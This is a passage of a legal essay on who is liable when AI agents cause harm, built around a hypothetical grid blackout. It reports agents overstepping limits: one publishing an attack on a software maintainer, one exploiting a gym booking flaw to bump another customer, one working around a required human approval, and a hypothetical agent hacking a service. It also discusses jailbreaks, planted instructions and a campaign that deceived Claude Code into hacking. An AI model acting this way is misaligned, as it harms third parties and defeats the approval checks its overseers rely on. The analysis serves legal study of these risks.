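In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user could answer a claim by saying that the machine acted by itself. In a negligence case, that would depend largely on what the user could have foreseen. In Krook's example, a user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write some text and press send, so they might be liable if the text is defamatory. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions after a single prompt is harder to predict. Krook expects negligence claims to become easier as the failings of AI agents become common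 knowledge, because courts ask what an ordinary person would have foreseen.

### Agents as dangerous animals

To avoid arguments about fault, Krook suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971, the British statute on harm done by animals. The user would be the agent's "keeper". As Krook reads the Act, a keeper is strictly liable if the animal belongs to a dangerous species and the keeper knows this. The equivalent of a dangerous species might be an agent with a known tendency to commit crimes, an agent without safeguards, or an openly released model that nobody had tested properly. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would have to pay, however careful they had been.

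Krook sees the weakness in this proposal. An agent might never have behaved dangerously before, and if misalignment is "random and sporadic", its user may have no warning. Strict liability that depends on what the user knew would then fail in the same cases as negligence.

English law has traditionally avoided this difficulty for some animals by treating tigers differently from dogs. The keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if that tiger had always been gentle, because tigers are known to be dangerous. The keeper of a dog is generally liable without fault only if they knew about the trait that led to the harm. Krook's version combines the two rules. If legislators classed AI agents with tigers, it would no longer matter that a user had no warning of the danger.

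That would be too harsh on someone whose agent only sorts their email. The danger depends less on the model than on what the agent can reach, so a rule of this kind would make more sense for agents that control power grids than for agents in general. The rule would also have to identify the keeper correctly. The employee in the blackout uses the agent for a few hours a day, while the grid company decides where it works and what it controls, so the company is a more natural choice. For users, Krook recommends strict liability where the risk is common knowledge, along with a separate offence of knowingly bypassing safeguards.

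### The attack on a software maintainer

Two small incidents in 2026 show what warnings users may get. In February, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh describes the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

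The person running the agent later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work, but denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Their messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long, and when it reported a comment from another programmer, they tended to reply "you respond, dont ask me".

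The operator also released the agent's standing instructions, a file called its "soul" document. The instructions called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to champion free speech and not to back down when it was right. They also told it not to be offensive or leak private information, and that "everything else is fair game". The Shamblog points out that none of this resembles a jailbreak. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

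Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand. He bases these estimates partly on how quickly the agent produced long, researched posts during 59 hours of continuous activity. No outsider has seen the agent's full records.

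If the operator ordered the attack, this is another case of a user who wanted the harm. If not, the operator was probably still negligent. An agent told to blog often and argue back, with nobody reading its posts before they're published, is likely to eventually publish something untrue or hurtful about a real person. To be negligent, the operator didn't need to foresee that Shambaugh would be the target.

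The operator's conduct after the attack is harder to excuse. They kept the agent running for another six days and, by their own account, responded to the complaints only by telling it to "act more professional". By then they knew what it could do, so if it had attacked a second maintainer during those six days, they could hardly have claimed they had no warning.

### The gym booking

In the other incident, an Australian man named Andrew asked an agent built with OpenClaw, the same software that ran MJ Rathbun, to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a way around the booking limits and reserved classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a place. It tested this by removing the person at the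 top of the list, then told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to undo this, it said it could not.

Many readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. If it is accurate, his two requests should be judged differently. The first was innocent, and he had no obvious reason to expect an ordinary booking to involve a security flaw. But Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the agent told him it had booked months ahead, which the gym did not allow. So when he made the second request, he knew the agent had already bypassed one of the gym's rules. He was also asking for something that could easily disadvantage another customer.

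That makes the second request careless, but probably not criminal. Hacking offences usually require the person to know the access is unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked whether the agent could improve his position. He also tried to reverse the result and later had the agent write to the software provider about the flaw. Information Age quotes a security engineer who partly blames the booking system's broken checks.

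ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, published a notice about the incident the day after the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it. The agency warned that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve a goal but conflict with what the user intended. It advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve what they do. A user who has read this advice can no longer claim surprise that agents take shortcuts. In a negligence case, a lawyer could argue that a reasonable user would have known this even without reading the advice.

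Both men's cases are imperfect comparisons for the blackout, because each man had also set up the agent he instructed. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems, lists Andrew as a deployer. An employee who types a request into a system that someone else configured has made fewer of the choices that matter.

### What the employee had to know

The employee in version B is at fault for the deaths only if they knew, or should have known, that the agent could cut off customers without anyone's approval, and had some reason to expect that it might do so to save money. They did not need to foresee how a request to lower costs would bring down the grid.

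An employee who reasonably believed the agent could only read bills and write recommendations is not to blame. If the employee knew that the agent controlled the switches but never considered what it might do with them, they may have been negligent, depending largely on their training. A grid engineer should see the danger in giving such an agent an open-ended instruction to cut costs, while an accountant using a company-approved tool could reasonably assume that somebody had made it safe.

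Criminal recklessness would require warnings closer to those Knoller ignored. Suppose the agent had switched off a cooling system the week before to save electricity, and the employee had noticed, realised that people could have died, and repeated the request without adding any limits. A jury might well convict on those facts. Merely having read that AI agents sometimes misbehave would probably not be enough. A Just Security article expresses doubt that general awareness of risk would make even a developer criminally liable, and an ordinary user knows much less about the model.

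The employee's duty to supervise has limits too. Krook argues that nobody can review every decision an agent makes, and that people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much. It is also often unclear which decisions are critical. But in a control room, disconnecting a district is clearly critical, and an employee who knew the agent could do this should have asked to see its plan before it acted.

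In version B as described, the employee is therefore not guilty of a crime and probably deserves little or no blame for the request. Their conduct after the power failed could change that. An employee who realised on the first of the ten days that the agent was causing the blackout, and could have stopped it or alerted someone, would share the blame for the deaths that doing so would have prevented.

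## The person who defeats the safeguards

In version C of the blackout, the model's safeguards would have kept the power on, but somebody got around them. The employee might have jailbroken the agent, perhaps with a jailbreak that someone else had published. A stranger might have planted instructions in a document the agent read. Or somebody might have stripped the safeguards from a downloadable model that the grid company later installed. These four people want different things, and some know much more than others about the harm to come.

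### What each of them intends and can foresee

A user who jailbreaks an agent to do harm knows the target and wants the result, and the jailbreak makes this easier to prove. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two hypothetical users of a research agent that breaks copyright law. One asks for a report on market trends, unaware that the agent will copy protected material to write it. The other has read online about how the agent behaves and uses a jailbreak to make it take everything from a competitor's private site. The paper treats the second user's prompt as direct evidence of intent.

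Some people who jailbreak an agent mean no harm. An engineer might bypass a safeguard because it keeps blocking a routine maintenance command. But the block also serves as a warning, so the engineer cannot easily claim to have seen no risk.

Someone who publishes a jailbreak may want attention, money or a chance to embarrass the developer. They can foresee that some readers will misuse it, but usually not who or for what. This is rarely enough to make them an accomplice under American law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is stricter. It makes it a crime to supply a tool believing that others are likely to use it for hacking, which might cover some jailbreaks.

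The nearest real case involves people who allegedly sold a way around AI safeguards. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people under laws on computer fraud, copyright protection and racketeering, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It later named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as the main developers of tools for evading safeguards. Futurism reports that Microsoft divided the network into "creators, providers, and users". Members allegedly broke into customers' accounts and sold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025). Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) lists deterring others as one reason for the lawsuit. Because the defendants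 allegedly used stolen passwords, the case is a poor guide to whether publishing a jailbreak is unlawful by itself.

A person who plants instructions wants the agent to disobey the people it works for. Someone who writes a command for one company's agent probably knows roughly what it will do, but someone who leaves a command on a public web page telling any agent that reads it to send them money can't know whether the reader will be a shopping assistant or a control-room agent. The agent's user is often one of the victims. An employee who asks an agent to summarise a document containing a hidden command is much like the wife who passed on the poisoned apple. Mukherjee and Chang apply the same doctrine of innocent agency to the AI system itself.

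Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloadable model might be a researcher, a novelist tired of refusals or a criminal. If they keep the altered model and use it to do harm, they are in the same position as a user who jailbreaks a model. If they post it online, they can foresee every kind of misuse the safeguards were meant to prevent, though not any particular crime. Nobody can recall the copies, and the original developer cannot cut off people who run the model on their own computers.

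### Does a jailbreak relieve the developer?

A developer sued over version C would argue that the jailbreak was an intervening cause. The families would reply that the safeguards were meant to withstand jailbreaks. Suppose a landlord fits a flimsy lock and a burglar forces it. The burglar acts deliberately and criminally, but a lock is there to keep burglars out, so it would be strange if the burglary excused the landlord. Under a similar principle in American law, as Mukherjee and Chang explain it, a later act does not relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability if it falls within the risk that the wrongdoer created.

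Mukherjee and Chang make the developer's liability depend on how good the safeguards were. They would have courts examine an AI system's design and records for evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and guarded against. If a user maliciously gets past robust safeguards, a court can treat this as an unforeseeable act for which the developer is not liable. If the safeguards were "brittle", meaning easy to get around when better ones were feasible, the developer remains liable for its own carelessness. If both the developer and the user were careless, the court can divide the damages between them.

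Even robust safeguards do not give a developer a complete defence, because manufacturers must design against reasonably foreseeable misuse. Mukherjee and Chang cite a case in which a court held Goodyear liable for a high-speed crash. The tyres were rated for 85 miles per hour, but the company could foresee that someone would fit them to a sports car and drive faster.

Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of the copyright example is less clear. In it, the developer built the agent to gather data quickly, made legal compliance a lower priority and relied on a list of banned sites that was easy to evade. Its own tests had shown that the agent would break the law. Mukherjee and Chang write that the user's malicious prompt "can become a superseding cause", the American term for an intervening cause that ends the earlier wrongdoer's liability. They then say that the developer's negligence may still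 support contributory liability. Copyright law has separate rules on contributing to someone else's infringement, which might allow both statements, but in an ordinary negligence case they would conflict. On the facts of the example, the better conclusion is that the user and the developer are both liable.

Every developer can foresee that somebody will probably jailbreak its model, even a well-protected one, though it can't predict how. Mukherjee and Chang themselves cite research from 2023 that found weaknesses even in extensively tested models, and Krook notes that jailbreaks still exist after more than twenty years of work on such attacks. A careful developer should usually win a negligence case, but on the ground that it took reasonable care, not that the jailbreak was unforeseeable.

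The choice between these defences affects who has to prove what. A claimant in a negligence case normally has to show that the developer was careless. Krook would require a developer that relies on an intervening cause to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that the model's safeguards were sufficient. Krook calls it "unconscionable" to let a developer with weak safeguards use this defence, and would reserve it for sophisticated jailbreaks.

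Whether a jailbreak counts as an intervening cause matters even more under strict liability, because it might be the developer's only remaining argument. If every jailbreak counted, strict liability would do very little for victims of deliberate misuse. Legislators who want developers to pay even when they are not at fault would therefore have to settle the question explicitly.

Krook also compares a jailbroken model to a product that somebody altered after it left the factory. In American product cases, the claimant has to show that nobody substantially altered the product. The comparison suits a model that someone has modified to remove its safeguards. It is less convincing for a jailbreak that consists only of words, because the words bring out behaviour the unaltered model was already capable of.

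Responsibility should also depend on timing. A developer has a much better excuse when a jailbreak is used for the first time than when it has already circulated for six months. Publishing a jailbreak helps criminals, but it also puts the developer on notice. The longer the developer leaves the weakness unfixed, the harder it is to blame the person who exploited it for all the resulting harm.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

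In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers got it to comply by deceiving it about the work's purpose.

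Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. They had to check the results because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

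The percentages measure labour, not responsibility. The operators set the goal and approved each serious step, so the campaign is an example of version A as well as version C.

Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, but did not name any individuals. It did not explain how it identified the hackers, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence".

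Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities, but reported no arrests. In a letter asking the company to testify, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) recognised its "central role" in detecting and disrupting the activity and approached it as a source of expertise rather than a suspect. The hearing that December focused on Anthropic's account of the activity, and the head of its Frontier Red Team gave evidence, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

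If a victim had sued, Anthropic could hardly have called the misuse unforeseeable, because it had reported other hackers using Claude for break-ins that summer. It would have had to argue that its precautions were reasonable. Its monitoring did eventually catch the hackers, but a false story had been enough to get Claude to attack real organisations. Outsiders cannot easily weigh these points, since nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing vigilant. Anthropic might also fail Krook's test for an intervening cause, because it identified a group and not a person.

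Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In each case Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. A developer can do little more to the people responsible, because it can close their accounts but cannot arrest them.

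### A crime of bypassing safeguards

Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. This would add little in a case like the blackout, where a user who wanted the harm is already guilty of a far more serious offence. It would be more useful when the police catch someone before any harm occurs, or when prosecutors can prove the jailbreak but not its connection to the damage. Krook also thinks it would let governments hold developers to strict safety standards and require users to comply as well.

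Krook is less sure about the offence when discussing it in detail, because it could place too heavy a burden on people who jailbreak models for research. Security researchers look for weaknesses by doing what an attacker would do. They know they are bypassing the safeguards, so an offence that required only knowledge would make them criminals. Such an offence would also conflict with negligence law as Mukherjee and Chang understand it. They say a developer's failure to test for jailbreaks is strong evidence of carelessness, and the developer would need someone to carry out those tests.

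Legislators could exempt anyone who has the developer's permission. This would protect hired testers, but it would also let developers decide who may look for their mistakes. Krook cites a test in which CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as people planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots they tried helped in more than half of their responses. A company might well refuse permission for a test likely to embarrass it. It is also unclear whether lying to a chatbot in this way would count as bypassing a safeguard.

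A better version of the offence would require an intention to commit or assist a serious crime. English burglary law already works partly this way, since a trespasser who enters a building intending to steal is guilty even if they take nothing. Researchers would then not be guilty, whether or not they had permission, and neither would an engineer trying to finish a maintenance job. The engineer would still be responsible for any resulting harm. Prosecutors would have to prove intention, which is harder, but the content of the jailbreak and the requests that followed it would often help them.

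This version would not cover a publisher who doesn't care what readers do. Legislators could add a separate offence of releasing a working bypass while knowing that others are likely to use it for serious crime. Researchers could protect themselves by telling the developer and allowing time for a repair before publishing. That would not work for a model stripped of its safeguards, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people hold.

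The law would also have to cover people who are not users, because someone who plants instructions may never have opened an account with the developer or typed anything to the agent. Existing hacking laws might cover them if a court accepted that taking control of somebody else's agent is unauthorised access to a computer.

### Who answers for version C

If the employee jailbroke the agent to cause a blackout, they are as guilty as in version A. If they only wanted to get past an irritating refusal, they were probably negligent, or reckless if they realised that the safeguard protected the power supply. The developer would share the civil liability if it already knew of the weakness or ordinary testing would have found it.

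The person who published the jailbreak is probably not guilty of the deaths. If the employee used it to cause the blackout deliberately, that crime almost exactly fits Moore's rule for an intervening cause. The publisher could still deserve blame for posting a working jailbreak for agents that run power grids without warning anyone. If the publisher had warned the developer three months earlier and the developer had done nothing, much of that blame would belong to the developer. Someone who sold the employee the jailbreak in order to help cause the blackout would be an accomplice.

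A stranger who planted instructions to cause the blackout is the main offender, and an employee who had no reason to be suspicious is blameless. The grid company may still be liable because it let an agent that controlled the switches read outside material, even though planted instructions are a well-known danger. The developer may also be liable if its model was unusually easy to fool. If the stranger only wanted to steal money from any agent that read the instructions, a charge over the deaths would depend largely on how obvious it was that an agent with dangerous powers might read them.

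Suppose, finally, that the grid company installed a model stripped of its safeguards because the original refused too many commands. Most of the blame belongs to the company, which knowingly put such a model in charge of a power supply. The person who removed the safeguards was careless to release the model to everyone, but is unlikely to be guilty of a crime over the deaths unless they meant to help cause such harm. The original developer could truthfully say that somebody had changed its product, but if it knew how easily others could remove the safeguards, it would still have to explain why it released a model capable of this harm.

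## The deployer who puts the agent to work

The grid company is involved in every version of the blackout. It chose to put an AI agent in the control room, decided which switches the agent could operate and how closely anyone would watch it, and kept whatever money the agent saved. The families would probably sue the company first because they know its name, it has more money than the employee, and the access it gave the agent is easier to prove than what went wrong inside a neural network.

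Regulators also tend to start with the deployer. According to Solicitors Journal, Hong Kong's banking regulator has told boards and senior managers that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". The journal adds that being accountable to a regulator is not the same as being legally liable.

Contracts can leave a deployer worse off. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls application developers and deployers the "squeezed middle" because they may have to pay for harm without being able to recover the cost from the company that made the model. The developer can write a disclaimer into its contract with the grid company, but the families never signed that contract and can still sue either company.

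### An airline's chatbot

An early ruling against a deployer was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt the impression that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The chatbot's message linked to a page that ruled this out for completed trips, and the airline refused a refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

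The tribunal rejected the argument that a company's software is a separate party responsible for its own actions, a defense that California has since restricted by statute. Beyond that, the case is a poor guide to cases of mass harm. The tribunal's decisions do not bind higher courts. Moffatt was a paying customer, which made it easy to find a duty of care, and the chatbot only supplied information that a person then acted on. The tribunal also did not have to divide blame among a developer, a deployer and a user.

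The ruling also gives little guidance on what careful deployment involves. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a comment by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, calls it unfortunate that the tribunal did not explain why the airline was negligent. Air Canada had offered no evidence about the chatbot, though it might have argued that the mistake was innocent because the chatbot had been thoroughly trained and tested. In a lawsuit over 400 deaths, lawyers could spend years arguing about whether the deployer had been careful enough.

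### The deployer's own negligence

To win a negligence claim, the families would first have to show that the grid company owed the victims a duty of care. IMDA's working group saw a difficulty here, because a company that owed a duty to every stranger its agent might harm would owe one to everyone.

American courts faced this problem after the New York blackout of 1977. A jury found the power company, Con Edison, grossly negligent. In *Strauss v Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court nevertheless held that the company owed no duty to a 77-year-old tenant who fell in a darkened common area of his building, because his landlord bought the electricity for that area. The judges wanted to limit the company's liability. A court that followed this ruling might let the grid company's own customers sue but reject a claim over the death of a visitor in a customer's flat.

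Breach would be easier to prove. IMDA's group generally agreed that a company falls short if it installs too few safeguards in the area it controls, and for a deployer that can include choosing the wrong job for the agent. A developer cannot anticipate every use of a general-purpose model, but the grid company knew its agent would operate switches. The group suggested matching supervision to risk, with light monitoring of routine tasks and human approval for significant decisions.

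An approval rule is not much use if the agent can get around it. IMDA describes a real agent that had fixed a software bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent worked around the requirement and released the fix. After incidents like this, a careful grid company would make disconnection impossible without a person's action, rather than rely on telling the agent to ask first.

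A negligence claim can fail if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, even if the harm is serious. IMDA's group discussed a hypothetical case in which Alice tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask before doing anything drastic, but she is asleep and the class may fill up, so the agent hacks the service and exposes other customers' data. The group thought that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, and that hacking was arguably too far removed from daily errands for anyone to have foreseen.

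Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The grid company could not easily argue that a blackout was unforeseeable.

### Is the agent like an employee?

Under vicarious liability, the families would not have to prove that the company was careless. But Solicitors Journal explains that courts would struggle to apply it directly to an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses AI at work.

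English law also recognises some duties that an organisation cannot hand to anyone else. The law firm Mills & Reeve cites the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust, which cannot escape liability for a faulty AI diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute. Courts usually find such duties where an organisation has taken charge of somebody, such as a patient or a pupil, so the duties may not extend to members of the public who need electricity.

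Judges or legislators could still decide to treat agents like employees, since the grid company selects the agent, sets its work, profits from it and can remove it at any time. They would then also have to decide what happens when the agent abandons its work.

Employers aren't liable for everything their workers do. If the bakery's driver goes two streets out of the way for a coffee and hits a cyclist, that is a detour, a minor departure from the job, and the bakery still pays. If the driver takes the van to the coast for the weekend and hits someone there, the driver is on a "frolic", and the bakery is not vicariously liable. The term comes from an English case of 1834, *Joel v Morison*. The UK Supreme Court applied the same idea in 2020, after an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. It held that Morrisons was not vicariously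 liable because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta, not the company's business.

An agent with a misaligned goal can still be doing its assigned work rather than going on a frolic. In version B, the agent was trying to lower the company's costs, as the employee had asked. It resembles an overzealous worker who does the job in a terrible way, and employers are often liable for the harm such workers cause.

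The reasons for the frolic rule don't fit Version D, although it looks more like a frolic because the agent pursued an aim that nobody had given it. A driver has a private life separate from the bakery's business, whereas the agent has no time off and was using the company's access throughout. The cyclist injured at the coast can also sue the driver, but the families could not sue the agent if a court excused the grid company. The agent's departure from its task is more like a brake failure than a driver's weekend at the coast, and a company that runs dangerous equipment has to guard against its failures.

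### Yao's three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) bases a general scheme of liability on comparisons like these. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when they share an intention, fit their plans together and adjust to one another. Yao thinks AI agents only imitate this, but well enough that people trust them and check them less. Harm follows when the agent departs from what the person authorised. Courts would look for that departure in the log, a timed record of instructions, tool calls and approvals.

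Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction and divides the second according to whether the person or the AI system sets the direction.

| Interaction | What happens | Matching legal doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls every step | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings |
| Collaborative planning, led by the person | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors, whose methods are generally not the client's responsibility |
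| Collaborative planning, led by the AI system | The system gives advice and the person carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | The agent replaces the goal with one that nobody approved | Frolic and detour for the user, strict product liability for the developer |

To classify a case, a court would examine the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connected that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission to take the step, and whether it did something high-risk without confirmation. An unauthorised step towards the user's goal still counts as collaborative planning. A step counts as drift if nothing connects it to that goal, or if the agent has adopted a new final aim.

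Yao applies the scheme to four cases. In the first, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, while he slept. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but a general request for access did not authorise it. Liability may fall on the developer, the tool provider or the deployer if the system had no spending limit or confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay.

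The second case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would assign responsibility according to how the interface presented the citations. The developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the interface presented them as genuine and gave no warning, but if it labelled them as unverified, the lawyers are mainly at fault for not checking them.

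Yao bases the third case on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies. In it, a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, though nobody asked it to. Yao classifies this as drift and holds the developer strictly liable.

The last case is the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The agent's ordinary work was collaborative planning, but it drifted from that work when it responded to a rejection with a personal attack. It published the attack without review, which was the same design problem as in the Davos case. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer may bear the main liability if its system allowed such posts without review.

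Yao uses these cases to derive a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements. The system must describe any high-risk action and get a person's confirmation before taking it. It must show its sources and its uncertainty when people are likely to rely on its advice. It must check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Finally, the company that controls the records must keep logs that reveal tampering. If logs are missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt that company's case. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode takes on more of the fault, but has not permitted everything the agent might do.

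The standard would give courts something concrete to check, though Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that people may get used to clicking "approve". The comparison with contractors is less convincing. People who hire contractors can be liable for choosing an incompetent one or for commissioning especially dangerous work, and an agent, unlike a human contractor, can't be sued. Yao deals with the second problem by shifting liability from the user to the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom. That might help Heyneman, but it wouldn't help the grid company, which decided what its agent could reach.

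### Strict liability for dangerous activities

If the families could not prove negligence, they might argue that putting an AI agent in charge of a grid is so dangerous that the company should pay regardless of fault. Some members of IMDA's group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour was like the escaping water in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous things.

In England this argument would probably fail because the rule in *Rylands* protects interests in land and does not cover death or personal injury, as the House of Lords said in *Transco v Stockport* (2003). Freshfields reports that the taskforce found few other routes to strict liability for AI in English law. The taskforce concluded that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so in the blackout the families would bear the loss.

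American law is more promising because its rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers injuries. Under a widely used formulation, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. The grid company could reply that a manual lock on the switches would have made the agent safe enough. That might defeat the strict liability claim, but if the company had no such lock, it would be admitting negligence. The common use requirement also means that the case for strict liability would weaken if most grid companies adopted unsupervised agents, even though more people would then be exposed to the danger.

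Some of IMDA's group worried that strict liability would also treat a company that spent heavily on safeguards the same as one that spent nothing. Others answered that even careful companies knew agents are unpredictable and chose to use them anyway. That answer is persuasive for a grid company, which could have used the agent to find savings without giving it access to the switches.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

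Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems before anything goes wrong. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

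None of these duties applies yet. They were postponed in July 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027 for the standalone systems listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Deployers already have to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendments softened that duty.

Even after 2027, the rules might not cover the agent in the blackout. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. But the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that a system does not perform a safety function if it is intended solely for optimisation, efficiency, automation or a similar purpose. The supplier sets that purpose. A grid company could therefore argue that an agent bought to lower costs is not high-risk,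 even though it can cut off power to a region. A regulator could reply that controlling the switches goes well beyond optimisation.

A missing log or an untrained supervisor could help the families prove negligence, because courts consider legal requirements when deciding what reasonable care involves. But breaking these rules would not by itself entitle the families to damages.

### Lessons from self-driving cars

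The grid company might argue that it had too little control over the agent to be responsible. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, supports part of this argument by comparing AI agents with self-driving cars. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility moves to the company behind the technology. For civil claims, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

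Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. At the lowest two, the agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision and the user remains largely liable. At the middle levels, responsibility begins to move to developers and integrators. At the fifth, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and its developers and providers bear more of the liability.

The reasoning is sound for someone who cannot intervene, which in the blackout describes the employee better than the company. Unlike a passenger, who chooses only a destination, the grid company chose what the agent could control. British law also protects the driver only if the government has authorised the vehicle as self-driving, and nobody had checked the grid company's agent in a comparable way.

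If liability fell as control fell, a deployer could also reduce its exposure by supervising less. Courts should therefore also consider any control the deployer could have kept but did not. Interface's own wording, the control users can "realistically exercise", is compatible with this. Greater autonomy is then a good reason to hold the developer liable too, but not to release a deployer that could have limited the agent's access.

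### What the grid company owes

In version B, the grid company should pay for the deaths because of its own negligence. It gave the agent an open-ended instruction to cut costs and let it disconnect a region without anyone's approval. The company is not vicariously liable for the employee, who did no wrong. Yao's scheme would not treat the blackout as a frolic, because cutting supply was a means of cutting costs.

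The company's best defence would be that it had installed an approval step and the agent got around it. A court would then have to decide whether a software-only safeguard was good enough for a power grid. Even if it was, the company would have to explain why the power stayed off for ten days. An operator that cannot take back control by hand has made a second mistake, and that mistake may account for most of the deaths in a long heat wave.

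A criminal conviction would need more. English courts can convict a company of corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers ran its activities played a substantial part in a gross breach of its duty of care. A company might face that charge if its senior managers had ignored an earlier incident.

In version C, the company's liability depends on who defeated the safeguards and why. If the employee carelessly jailbroke the agent to finish a routine job, the company is vicariously liable even if it supervised everyone properly. If the employee wanted to cause a blackout, the Morrisons decision suggests that the company is not vicariously liable, but it could still be negligent for letting one person with one agent black out the region.

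If a stranger planted the instructions, the grid company should be liable alongside the stranger, because it controlled the agent's access and what the agent could read. The company could cite the taskforce's view that deployers are unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of AI. Freshfields reports that the taskforce compared this with a knife manufacturer, which generally isn't liable for a stabbing. But a manufacturer loses control of a knife when it sells it, and the taskforce made exceptions for AI that is obviously dangerous and for misuse that the defendant could and should have prevented. In practice, the company would probably pay all the damages. It could then seek a contribution from a developer that was also at fault, unless it had given up that right in the contract.

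## The developer who builds the agent

The families could also sue the developer directly. The developer usually knows more about the model than anyone else, because it trained and tested the model and may have heard about strange behaviour from hundreds of other customers. It can also correct a fault for all those customers at once, while a grid company can protect only its own region.

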